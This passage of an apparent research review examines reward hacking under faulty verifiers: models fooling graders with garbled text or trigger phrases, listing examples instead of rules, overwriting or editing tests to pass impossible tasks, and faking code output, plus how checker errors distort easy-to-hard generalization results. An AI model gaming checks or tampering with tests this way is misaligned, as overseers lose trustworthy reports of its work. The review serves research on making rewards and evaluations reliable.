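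Training with the more accurate grader lost most of the gain. According to Gupta and Joshi, the grader's rewards diverged from GPT-4o's judgments at around step 450, so a shorter experiment could have missed the problem. GPT-4o is itself a model grader, but it had agreed closely with human labels on 1,000 ordinary responses.

The researchers also tried to fool graders with responses such as blank characters and garbled text. Simple patterns like these fooled every grader that writes out its reasoning, fine-tuned or not, in up to 77.9% of cases. So the original model had weaknesses too, but the policy apparently didn't find them during training.

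Graders that give a verdict without written reasoning were much harder to fool, and a training run with one showed no exploitation. One such grader, xVerify-3B, also had a precision of 90% and a recall of 78% on the fixed test, so a grader can be both accurate and hard to exploit. But Aletheia's code graders needed written reasoning most on near-correct programs, and longer reasoning improved the grading of olympiad proofs. Graders may therefore need written reasoning on difficult solutions, even though it made these answer graders easy to fool.

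Garbled text takes no more skill to produce on an olympiad problem than on a school exercise, so this exploit remains available on the hardest problems, where correct responses are rarest.

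## Experiments on models: passing without solving, and training on faulty rewards

An exploit that works on every problem does the most damage if models use it when they can't solve a problem honestly. Researchers have tested whether models do this by giving them tasks of different difficulty and a checker with a known weakness. Others have trained models on faulty rewards to see what the models learn.

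### Listing examples instead of finding a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* uses logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that explains the labels, for example that trains with a red car go east. The checker applies the rule to the same trains and accepts it if the results match all the labels.

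A model can pass this checker by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule. Some responses did this openly, while others looked like rules but named particular cars. To detect both kinds, the researchers rename every train and car and check the response again. A real rule still works because renaming doesn't change properties such as a car's color, but a response that relies on the old names fails.

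The 1,000 puzzles have 20 levels of complexity. Across all the models, 40 responses in levels 1 to 10 passed the original check but failed the renaming test, compared with 458 in levels 11 to 20. GPT-5 Mini gave no such responses at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort. Eight models not trained with RLVR gave none, although the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models.

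These counts overstate the effect of difficulty, because models fail more of the harder puzzles and only a failure can become a false pass. The next table corrects for this using the published accuracies. It divides each model's false passes by the number of puzzles the model failed to solve, which gives the checker's false positive rate for that model.

| Model | False passes, levels 11–15 | Share of failures | False passes, levels 16–20 | Share of failures |
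|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 147 | 67% | 184 | 76% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 23 | 35% | 59 | 42% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 14 | 11% | 18 | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 5% | 1 | 1% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 3 | 1% | 7 | 3% |

For GPT-5 Mini at high effort, false passes more than doubled between the two groups of levels, but failures did too, so the false positive rate rose only from 35% to 42%. At medium effort, the rate fell slightly. The clearest increase was for GPT-5 Nano, from 57% in levels 6 to 10 to 76% in the hardest levels. Nano produced almost three quarters of all the false passes, so the headline comparison mostly reflects one small model's results. Without Nano, there are 4 false passes in the easier half and 128 in the harder half.

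The effect of reasoning effort is more convincing, because passes by listing rose even though the model left fewer puzzles unsolved. In levels 11 to 20, GPT-5 Mini failed to solve about 415 puzzles at low effort and passed the checker on none of them by listing. At high effort it failed to solve about 205, but passed the checker on 82 of them by listing.

For most of these models, precision (the share of passes that were real solutions) fell on the hardest levels, regardless of how the false positive rate changed. GPT-5 Nano solved about 3% of the hardest puzzles and passed another 74% by listing, so its precision was about 4%. Precision was 65% for GPT-5 Mini at high effort and 99% for GPT-5.

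RLVR doesn't always produce this behavior. OLMo-3 32B was trained with RLVR and produced no false passes, while OLMo-3.1, which had the same training for longer, produced 13. To test the effect of the checker directly, the researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps each. They rewarded one copy using the original checker and the other using the renaming test.

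With the original checker, a response's reward and its score on the renaming test rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept rising while the test score leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With the better checker, the two stayed together throughout. This is good evidence that training with a weak checker can lead a model to learn the shortcut, and that a better checker can prevent this. But there was only one run with each checker, and the results aren't split by difficulty. The puzzles are also unusual because every one allows the same easy shortcut.

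### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) tests the extreme case, in which no correct solution can pass. It uses programming tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, with the tests altered to contradict the task description. For example, if the description implies that a function should return 2 for some input, the altered test might require 3. The model's main instructions are to follow the description and to stop if the tests are wrong, so every pass is a false positive.

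On tasks with one altered value, GPT-5 passed 76% of those from SWE-bench but only 2.9% of those from LiveCodeBench. The larger programs in SWE-bench could explain the gap, but so could the extra tools the models had there. The instructions also had a large effect. The table shows GPT-5's pass rates on a second version of the tasks, in which two tests contradict each other.

| Instructions | SWE-bench tasks | LiveCodeBench tasks |
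|---|---|---|
| Strict: stop if the tests are wrong | 54% | 1% |
| Loose: implement the description, don't edit the tests | 66% | Over 85% |

With loose instructions, GPT-5 passed more of the simpler tasks. The gap in the first row therefore reflects how well the warning worked in each setting more than the complexity of the tasks.

The models in these experiments could read and edit the tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the pass rate fell to almost zero. Training normally uses hidden tests, but a policy can still learn over many steps what they reward. Exploits were harder to detect in larger programs. Language models that monitored the attempts caught 86% to 89% of the exploits on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks.

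Giving GPT-5 a way to flag a task for a human cut its pass rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%. The same option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate much less. A checker that rewards only passing tests would give no reward for flagging a task, so training would not reinforce it.

Impossible tasks also differ from very hard ones, because a model that can see two contradictory tests has evidence that it can't pass without cheating, while on a hard problem it may submit a wrong program that it has good reason to think is right. Impossible tasks don't always lead to exploits. In the Lean audit, two small provers attempted 20 unprovable statements, and the checker accepted none of their attempts.

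### When honest rewards run out

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, varied the difficulty of the problems during training. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode programming problems. They deliberately let the models overwrite the tests but never prompted them to. The reward was 0.5 for code that compiled and another 3 for passing every test.

On medium and hard problems, both models went through the same three stages in all five repetitions. In many responses during the first 10 steps, the models tried to replace the tests, but most of the replacements still contained checks that the model's own program failed. For about the next 15 steps, the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly and rarely succeeded. They then went back to replacing the tests, now with tests that any program would pass, and this behavior soon dominated training.

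By the end of training, Phi-4-mini tampered with the tests in 99.9% of its responses to new problems when it could. With tampering blocked, it solved 1.2% of them, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained with protected tests.

When Wu and Tang switched to easy and medium problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them legitimately and never reached the third stage. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer of them, still reached it. Because changing the problems changes more than the success rate, a second experiment kept the problems the same and limited how many correct responses could influence each update. The limits ranged from 50 down to 10 out of 256 responses. Both models turned to tampering sooner when the limit was lower.

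GRPO helps explain this. In a group of 16, a response that passes gets an advantage of about 3.9 if no other response passes, but about 0.9 if eight others solve the problem honestly.

*Kevin* (2025), which trains a model to write programs for graphics processors, gives the same explanation for a problem in its early training runs. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference program instead of writing a faster one. The copies were probably the only responses in their groups to earn a reward, so training reinforced them strongly. The developers switched to a 32-billion-parameter model, but it still left the difficult parts of some programs untouched until they made the checker stricter. The paper gives no rates, so this is only a case report.

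Wu and Tang acknowledge that real training systems don't normally let a model edit its own tests, and that protecting the tests is the simpler remedy. Even when models could edit the tests, only two of eight in a study by Khalifa and colleagues (2026) learned to overwrite them through reinforcement learning alone, according to Gupta and Joshi. The experiment on scarce rewards is still the best evidence here that difficulty can cause exploitation, because it changed only the supply of legitimate rewards.

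### Longer tasks

Program length measures difficulty independently of any model's success rate. *SpecBench* (2026) compares it with a score for reward hacking, expressed as a gap in percentage points. Among the worst runs (the 90th percentile), the gap grows by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The paper's explanation is that tests check features one at a time, while the number of ways features can interact grows much faster. Size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2 = 0.21$).

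The gap is smaller for more capable models, and GPT-5 listed trains far less often than GPT-5 Nano did. Both results suggest that how often models pass without solving the task depends on how far the task exceeds their ability. More capable models generally passed more of the tasks in ImpossibleBench, but this is consistent with the other results because those tasks can't be passed honestly, so extra ability can only help a model find an exploit.

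*SWE-Marathon* (2026) shows that frequent attempts to exploit a checker need not produce false positives. It examined 20 software tasks that take agents many hours. On 15 of them, at least one run attempted an exploit, using 5% to 45% as much text as honest work on the same task. None of the attempts earned a reward. The paper included no shorter tasks for comparison, so it doesn't show whether task length made attempts more common.

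### Similar errors, different outcomes

Experiments that train models on faulty rewards have produced seemingly conflicting results. In theory, random checker errors only slow learning as long as $J$, the checker's recall minus its false positive rate, is positive. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested errors that follow a pattern. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract long decimal numbers, a task that a program can grade exactly, and deliberately added errors to the checker. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with the correct checker.

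Random errors at moderate rates slowed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers in a common format had the same result, because the models learned to use another one. Even a checker that rejected every correct answer in English only delayed training. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to fool the language detector.

False positives did more harm. One checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it accepted nearly every response, which left the model almost nothing to learn from, and accuracy stopped improving. Another accepted any response that contained a particular word. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy leveled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and collapsed to 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% with the correct checker.

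The two words had different effects because of the behavior that came with them. Models that learned to write "Certainly" put it in front of otherwise normal working. Models that learned to write "python" began to write code they couldn't run, then made up its output. To measure this, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

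Here $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage that response $y_i$ would get from a perfect checker. A negative $C(t)$ means responses with the trigger are worse than average. The researchers repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common phrases with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before they did any damage.

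A checker can therefore start with a low error rate and still become unreliable during training. If a trigger appears in 5% of responses and the checker is otherwise perfect, $J$ begins at about 0.95, but it falls as the policy learns the trigger. Similarly, in the experiment with approximate answers, a checker that accepted errors on only one side of the right answer accepted fewer wrong answers at first than one that accepted errors on both sides, but it trained worse models. This was apparently because it pushed them to always overestimate or always underestimate.

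Egashira and colleagues kept the difficulty of the sums fixed, but their measure suggests that the protection correct rewards gave in these experiments could disappear on harder problems. Suppose a trigger appears only in wrong responses. In a large group with a true pass rate of $p$, its conditional advantage is $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, which is −1 at a pass rate of 50% but only −0.07 at 0.5%. When nearly every response fails, training would barely penalize the trigger, so correct rewards would do little to remove it if it were rare.

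### Wrong reference answers

Some earlier studies concluded that RLVR works almost as well with wrong reference answers as with right ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) found that this result came partly from mislabeled data. As mentioned earlier, 16.4% of the "wrong" answers, which Qwen2.5-Math-7B had generated, were actually correct. Zhu and Kang removed these and trained the same model on 12,769 problems with only wrong reference answers.

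The model trained with wrong answers scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on the AIME and 8.5 lower on another school competition than a model trained on correct answers. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The average loss grew with the share of wrong answers, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. Five modified training algorithms, including one designed for noisy rewards, did not recover the loss.

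The policy finds these wrong answers unusually easily because they are its own mistakes. Its average reward was 149% higher with the wrong answers as references than with the correct ones. After training, the model did slightly better than before with one attempt per problem, but worse with several. By the theory of random errors, accuracy should have collapsed, because recall is zero when every reference is wrong, which makes $J$ negative. The likely reason it did not is that a wrong answer to one problem is useless on the next, so there was no single wrong method for the model to learn. Training could still reinforce its existing habits and the required format.

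A second experiment used errors that people had made. Zhu and Kang corrected mistakes in 372 of 600 training examples for translating questions into database queries. Models trained on the corrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than models trained on the originals.

Neither experiment varied the difficulty of the training problems. In a breakdown by benchmark, the loss was largest on the AIME, the hardest one, at 11.4 points compared with 8.6 on MATH-500. But the two years of the AIME used contain only 60 problems, so the difference is about two problems. The breakdown also compares the difficulty of test problems, which need not be related to errors on hard training problems.

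### Two results on weak tests

Injected errors allow controlled experiments, but developers have to deal with the errors already in their datasets. Two studies trained models on programming problems whose tests were already weak and got very different results.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia trained models of 7 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics and then on contest programming. When the researchers mixed in problems from another dataset whose tests sometimes accepted wrong programs, accuracy on a held-out test set dropped suddenly partway through training. In a separate experiment, they added problems whose tests were unverified or rejected the official solution, and accuracy stopped improving early.

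Chen and colleagues suspect that the weak tests taught the model to ignore special cases or to write simple programs that are too slow. This is plausible, since weak contest tests tend to miss slow programs, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The added problems may have differed from the rest in other ways, and the researchers don't report whether slow programs became more common.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* is a more careful experiment. It fixed its main hypotheses and analyses before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterward. The experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP collection. Five runs used rewards from the original tests, about three per task, and five used rewards from about 105 newer tests per task. Each run lasted 400 steps.

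The weak original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two groups differed by only 0.20 points on 292 new tasks. The upper confidence limit on the loss was 0.75 points, below the 1.5 points that the study had set as the largest negligible loss. The difference was small partly because the original tests sometimes accepted correct programs that the newer tests wrongly rejected. Still, close to half of the extra reward came from programs with real bugs, and rewarding them did no measurable harm.

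The policy also didn't learn to produce more buggy programs. Untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes, and the share of rewards that went to false positives didn't grow even in 800-step runs with two other small models, although the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise in one of them. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 buggy programs were different, so the weak tests had rewarded many separate mistakes, with no common trick for the policy to repeat.

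The study also reports that a task's false positives during training depended on how leaky its tests were and hardly at all on its difficulty. The correlation with leakiness was 0.80, and 0.79 after controlling for difficulty. This is weaker evidence against an effect of difficulty than it looks, because the study defines leakiness as the share of passing programs that are wrong (one minus precision), which already includes part of any such effect.

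### Errors that a policy can find and repeat

Gupta and Joshi argue that most of these results can be explained by whether the policy can find an error and reproduce it. They call a false positive exploitable if the policy can do both. An error confined to one task may be exploitable there, but the policy can't use it on other tasks.

| Study | Faulty reward | Can the policy reuse the error on other problems? | Effect on real skill | Did training difficulty vary? |
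|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egashira and colleagues | Random errors | No | Slower learning | No |
| Egashira and colleagues | A word that always passes | Yes | Plateau or collapse | No |
| *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* | Lists pass as rules | Yes | Leveled off | No |
| Wu and Tang | Tests the policy can replace | Yes | Collapse on hard problems | Yes |
| Zhu and Kang | The model's own wrong answers | Mostly not | Loss of 8 to 10 points | No |
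| *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* | Too few tests | Mostly not | No measurable loss | No, but the analysis controls for it |
| Chen and colleagues | Weak contest tests | Probably | Sudden drop | No |

This could also explain why weak tests did so much more harm in contest programming than on short Python tasks. A model that habitually uses a slow but simple method can pass weak tests on many contest problems, while a bug in one short function rarely helps it pass the tests for another. The models in the contest experiment were also larger and already much better at reasoning, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation. Other contest experiments found smaller effects. The better tests built by He and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues raised their trained models' single-attempt scores by less than three points.

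Reward errors that a policy can't exploit can still ruin training if they leave almost no reward for correct reasoning. When Zhu and Kang replaced the reference answers with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points worse than before training. The policy couldn't exploit this error because it couldn't predict the numbers, but rewards went occasionally to lucky guesses and almost never to correct reasoning.

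Whether an error is exploitable also depends on the policy. According to Gupta and Joshi, *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which 94% of responses became the phrase "Thought Process:" because the model grader accepted it. Any policy can write that phrase, but finding a bug in a proof checker takes far more skill, so a weak policy may never produce an exploit for training to reinforce.

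Harder problems remove the rewards for genuine solutions that compete with the rewards for either kind of exploit, but they don't necessarily make the exploits easier to find. The evidence for this comes mainly from Wu and Tang, with two small models and an exploit that the experimenters deliberately left open.

Hard problems can be the most useful ones to train on if their answers have been carefully checked. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on math problems. Training on all 49,000 problems raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 62.2% to 63.3%, while training on only the 2,200 that it had solved in at most 6 of 16 attempts raised the score to 65.9%. But the researchers had already discarded every problem that the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 couldn't solve reliably, because many of those turned out to be ambiguous or garbled. A better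 model could therefore confirm the answers to the hard problems that remained.

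## What checkable problems show about problems people cannot check

Developers would eventually like to train models on problems whose answers nobody can check, but they can't measure how well a training method works on such problems. Researchers instead experiment in a subject where every problem has a known answer. They train a model with labels for the easy problems only, then measure its accuracy on the hard ones. If the model does well, it shows easy-to-hard generalization, which researchers take as evidence that people could supervise work beyond their own ability by supervising easier work.

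The hard problems in these experiments still have to be scored, usually by an automatic checker. If the checker is less accurate on hard problems, the experiment's conclusion may be wrong.

### The founding studies

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested Llama-2-70b on hard questions from four datasets, including college science and multi-step arithmetic. In the main experiment, the model saw eight or ten solved examples in its prompt, either easy or hard, or none at all. The study's main measure is the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

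$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

Each term is a model's accuracy on the hard questions when it is given easy examples, hard examples or no examples. An SGR of 100% means that easy examples helped as much as hard ones. SGR was between 70% and 100% for six human measures of difficulty, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. It was lower when the gap in difficulty was very large. For example, on college science questions it fell from 74% with eighth-grade examples to 57% with third-grade ones. Hase and colleagues concluded that supervising models on problems people struggle to label may be easier than researchers had thought.

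Ten examples can't teach a model college physics, and Hase and colleagues believe the examples draw out knowledge the model already has. But SGR can also be high because the labels on the hard examples are often wrong, which makes training on them less useful and the easy examples look better by comparison. In one of the study's experiments, easy examples with 10% of their labels wrong were more useful for training than hard examples with 20% wrong.

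In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) hoped that a grader would generalize to hard problems better than a solver, since judging a solution is often easier than writing one. They trained a grader on solutions to levels 1–3 of the MATH competition problems, then used it to reward a model on levels 4 and 5. Their best 7-billion-parameter model scored 34.0% on 500 test problems, compared with 33.0% for an earlier model trained on all five levels.

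| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| PPO, easy problems, answer matching | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| PPO, all problems, with the grader | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| DPO, easy problems, with the grader | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| DPO, all problems, with the grader | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |

Nearly all of the improvement is on the easy problems. On the hard ones, the two best runs gained 1.1 points, or about three problems out of roughly 260, which could easily be chance. One of those runs trained on no hard problems, and when Sun and colleagues added some to its training, accuracy on hard problems fell below its level before training. The 34.0% is therefore weak evidence that the grader gave useful rewards on hard problems.

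Their results for choosing among finished solutions are better evidence. Weighting votes by the grader's scores beat a simple majority vote, and by more on hard problems than on easy ones. In programming, using a grader trained on introductory problems to choose among 16 programs from a 34-billion-parameter model raised the model's success rate on interview-level problems from 3.3% to 10.7%. But this is an easier test for a grader than reinforcement learning, because a model that isn't training on the grader's scores can't learn to exploit its mistakes.

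### What later work has added

Several newer studies give less reason for optimism. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used the graded answers of thousands of models to sort the questions in six datasets into ten bins of increasing difficulty, then fine-tuned models on one bin at a time. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty between the training and test bins widened, and accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model before fine-tuning. Human measures of difficulty barely correlated with these model-based ones, so the earlier studies' "hard" sets may have contained many questions that are easy for models.

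For supervision, though, how hard a question is for people matters more, because the worry is that people can't label the data. Sorting questions by graded answers also puts those with wrong answer keys in the hardest bins, and training on correct labels can't raise the score on them. This could make training on easy questions seem to carry over to hard ones worse than it does, although it wouldn't by itself push a model's accuracy below its starting point.

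Reinforcement learning results are mixed on whether training on easier problems helps with harder ones. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) trained separate models on five levels of difficulty and found that those trained on easier problems failed to generalize to harder ones, while those trained on the hardest levels also handled simple tasks. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) measured difficulty by the number of nodes and edges in the graph behind each planning task. Training on small graphs improved results on larger ones with nearly every method, and GRPO generalized best. The two results are compatible, because a larger graph may need only more steps of the same procedure, whereas a harder math problem may need a new idea.

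Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, asked whether the usual test problems are too convenient. They took pairs of solutions to school math problems, one right and one wrong, and added a distraction to one at random. In one version, the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with that solution. They also built datasets with very few wrong examples, and others that mixed math with political claims that have no correct answer. They tested methods that train on labels for easy problems and methods that use no labels, and none performed reliably. Combining the two helped only partly.

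The experimenters could see these failures because they knew the correct answers. On a task beyond human ability, a method that had learned to favor whatever a character agrees with might appear to work.

### How checker errors distort the score

Let $p$ be a model's true accuracy on the hard problems, $R$ the checker's recall and $F$ its false positive rate. The measured accuracy $m$ is

$$m = pR + (1-p)F$$

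Suppose a model solves 10% of the hard problems, and the checker accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. Correct and wrong answers each contribute 9 percentage points, so measured accuracy is 18%. An experimenter would conclude that training on easy problems had worked nearly twice as well as it had.

Checker errors can also understate how much skill carries over to harder problems. Suppose a model solves 60% of the easy problems and 60% of the hard ones. The checker is accurate on the easy problems, but on the hard ones it rejects every wrong answer and accepts only 60% of correct ones. Measured accuracy on the hard problems is then 36%, so the model appears to have lost 40% of its skill when all of it carried over. Strict answer matching would tend to cause this error, and weak contest tests the opposite one.

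Comparing two training methods on the same hard problems is safer than comparing easy problems with hard ones. If $R$ and $F$ are the same for both methods, then

$$m_A - m_B = (R - F)(p_A - p_B)$$

The better method still scores higher as long as $R - F$, which is Youden's $J$, is positive. With the 90%/10% checker, $J$ is 0.8, so a true lead of 10 points becomes a measured lead of 8 points. Checker errors distort the SGR even less, because it divides one difference by another and $J$ cancels out.

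The next table shows what happens when the error rates differ. The figures are invented, and the checker has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10% except where a row lists different rates.

| | No training | Easy training | Hard training | SGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Same checker errors for all three | 18% | 26% | 34% | 50% |
| 20% false positive rate after hard training | 18% | 26% | 41% | 35% |
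| 80% recall after hard training | 18% | 26% | 31% | 62% |

The third row could describe a model that learned, while training on hard problems, which wrong answers the checker accepts. The fourth could describe one that learned to write correct answers in forms the checker doesn't recognize. Stronger solvers can also make mistakes that are harder to catch, as Zhou and colleagues found with model graders. These differences matter most on hard problems, because when nearly every answer is wrong, one extra percentage point in the false positive rate raises the score about as much as one extra point of real accuracy.

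Even if a checker's error rates on each problem are the same for both methods, the comparison can be unfair when the methods improve on different problems. Suppose $J$ is 0.9 on half of the hard problems and 0.3 on the other half, perhaps because the answers in that second half are sets and intervals. Method A gains 4 points on the first half only, and method B gains 8 points on the second half only. The true average gain is 2 points for A and 4 for B, but the gain measured by the checker is 1.8 points for A and 1.2 for B.

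### Hard to solve, easy to check

In most of these experiments, the hard problems are harder to solve but not much harder to check. With an answer key, a four-option college physics question takes no more effort to grade than a third-grade one. Supervision fails when people can't check the work, and whether they can depends only partly on how hard the problem is to solve. Two mathematical results from 2026 illustrate the difference.

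The Jacobian conjecture concerns functions that take $n$ complex numbers to $n$ complex numbers using polynomials. Each such function has a Jacobian determinant, which is built from its derivatives. The conjecture was that if this determinant is a nonzero constant, the function can be reversed, so two different inputs never give the same output. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the AI model Claude Fable. The third of its three formulas, for example, is

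$$2z_1 - 3z_1^2 z_2 - z_1^3 z_3$$

At the point $(1, -3/2, 13/2)$, this formula gives $2 + 9/2 - 13/2 = 0$. With the other two formulas, the full output is $(-1/4, 0, 0)$. The points $(0, 0, -1/4)$ and $(-1, 3/2, 13/2)$ give the same output, so the function can't be reversed. The only other thing to check is the determinant, which is −2 everywhere.

The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) why the function was hard to find. A typical polynomial function of this degree would have to satisfy 1,329 equations for its determinant to be constant, with only about 120 coefficients to adjust in each formula. A brute-force search would therefore have been very unlikely to succeed. Checking the result took almost no time. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) report in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*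 that people had verified it in two proof assistants, Isabelle and Lean, by the end of the day it was announced. A developer could have written an exact checker for this problem years before anyone solved it.

Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture says that among $n$ points in the plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows hardly any faster than $n$. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had found arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ such pairs for some fixed $\delta > 0$. This is also a counterexample, but a computer can't check it by counting pairs, because the conjecture describes what happens as $n$ grows without limit and no single arrangement can refute it. In one explicit version of the argument, $\delta$ is only about $6 \times 10^{-38}$. Someone has to verify the result by following a proof that uses advanced number theory.

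Nine mathematicians describe the result in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the relevant number theory, and he quickly convinced himself that it was correct. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, writes that he lacks the background to assess it in detail. Victor Wang notes that the final argument fits in a few pages and that people might have been less willing to check the details of a longer one. Melanie Matchett Wood warns that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one.

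Wood also points out that this success doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. This question of precision would matter much more in training. Several experts can study one remarkable proof, but a single training step might produce 16 attempts at each of hundreds of problems, with most attempts wrong and some of the wrong ones persuasive.

Length alone doesn't make a proof hard to check if it is in a formal language. Some tasks that are easy to attempt, however, are hard to check. A typical software repair changes only a few lines, but whether it is acceptable depends on requirements that nobody has written as tests. In METR's study, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests, though the models, unlike human developers, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

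A benchmark of increasingly difficult competition problems measures how models handle problems that are harder to solve, but it gives much less evidence about how they handle work that is harder to check.

### How far the evidence carries

Some researchers see mathematics and code as the best place to study supervision because people can find and measure a checker's errors there. OpenAI calls mathematics a particularly clear testbed for reasoning, partly because people can check potential proofs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that rewards from checkers are often less noisy than human preferences, though they usually capture only a narrow notion of quality. Researchers can also fix the errors they find. He et al. more than tripled the precision of tests for one model's hardest contest problems, and SWE-Bench Pro's developers fixed or removed most of its tasks. A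 similar repair is hard to imagine for a reward based on whether people like an essay.

The opposing view is that rewards are least trustworthy where people most need them. With a fixed checker that accepts 90% of correct responses and 5% of wrong ones, precision falls from 95% to 8% as the pass rate drops from 50% to 0.5%. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, argues that these agents are often limited by the difficulty of verifying their work rather than by their ability. Repairs also tend to come late. Epoch AI found the errors in FrontierMath only after developers had been using the benchmark to compare models.

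Both views are consistent with the evidence and differ mainly on how far to extrapolate from it. The first view is right that a measured error rate is better than an unknown one, and that comparisons between training methods can hold despite a good deal of checker error. But researchers measured those rates where they had a trusted judge. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs reliable labels for the hard questions, so the results may not apply to problems such as unsolved scientific questions, where almost no amount of human effort could produce such labels. Problems that people can't check are also more likely than other hard problems to lack a short answer, a clear statement or a complete set of requirements, and each of these gaps makes checkers less reliable.

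Experiments on hard problems with known answers can rule out methods, because a method that fails on these problems is unlikely to work on problems without known answers. The experiments give much weaker evidence that a method is safe to rely on.

### What better measurements cost

The most direct remedy is to have experts grade a sample of responses to the hard problems. They can then estimate $R$ and $F$ and solve for the true accuracy:

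$$p = \frac{m - F}{R - F}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the first example above, it recovers 10% from the measured 18%. But it divides by $J$, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when $J$ is small.

Small samples make the corrected accuracy unreliable even when $J$ is large. If experts grade 100 wrong responses and the true false positive rate is 10%, their estimate could easily fall anywhere from 4% to 16% by chance. The corrected accuracy would then be anywhere from 16% down to 3%. In a test of movie recommendations, *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels of one kind, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes dividing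 the experts' labels between correct and wrong responses to minimize uncertainty. On hard problems, most labels should go to wrong responses, because at a true accuracy of 10%, an error in the false positive rate shifts the corrected accuracy nine times as far as an equal error in recall.

Having experts grade a sample of the policy's own accepted and rejected responses gives a more precise answer. Suppose the checker accepts 18% of responses, and experts grade 100 accepted and 100 rejected ones. If half of the accepted responses and about 1% of the rejected ones are correct, the true accuracy is about 10%, with a margin of error of roughly 2.5 points. For olympiad proofs, the experts in Pandit and colleagues' study needed about two and a half hours per solution, so this sample would take 500 hours. The result would describe one policy at one point in training. Reusing the checker's error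 rates for another model requires assuming that they are the same whichever model it grades, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* calls a judge-invariance assumption. This assumption is often false, at least for model graders.

The sample also has to come from the hard problems. Epoch AI estimated that a low share of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, but that estimate was a poor guide to the tasks OpenAI chose to audit because a model kept failing them.

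Adding a second checker is much cheaper than hiring experts, but its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose two checkers each accept 90% of correct responses and 5% of wrong ones, and only responses that both accept are rewarded. At a true pass rate of 0.5%, adding the second checker raises precision from 8% to 62% if their errors are independent. If the second checker accepts half of the wrong responses that the first accepts, precision reaches only 14%. In both cases, the checkers' rejections of correct responses are assumed to be independent, so together they accept 81% of correct responses. Shared mistakes are common among model graders and have occurred even among proof checkers written by different people.

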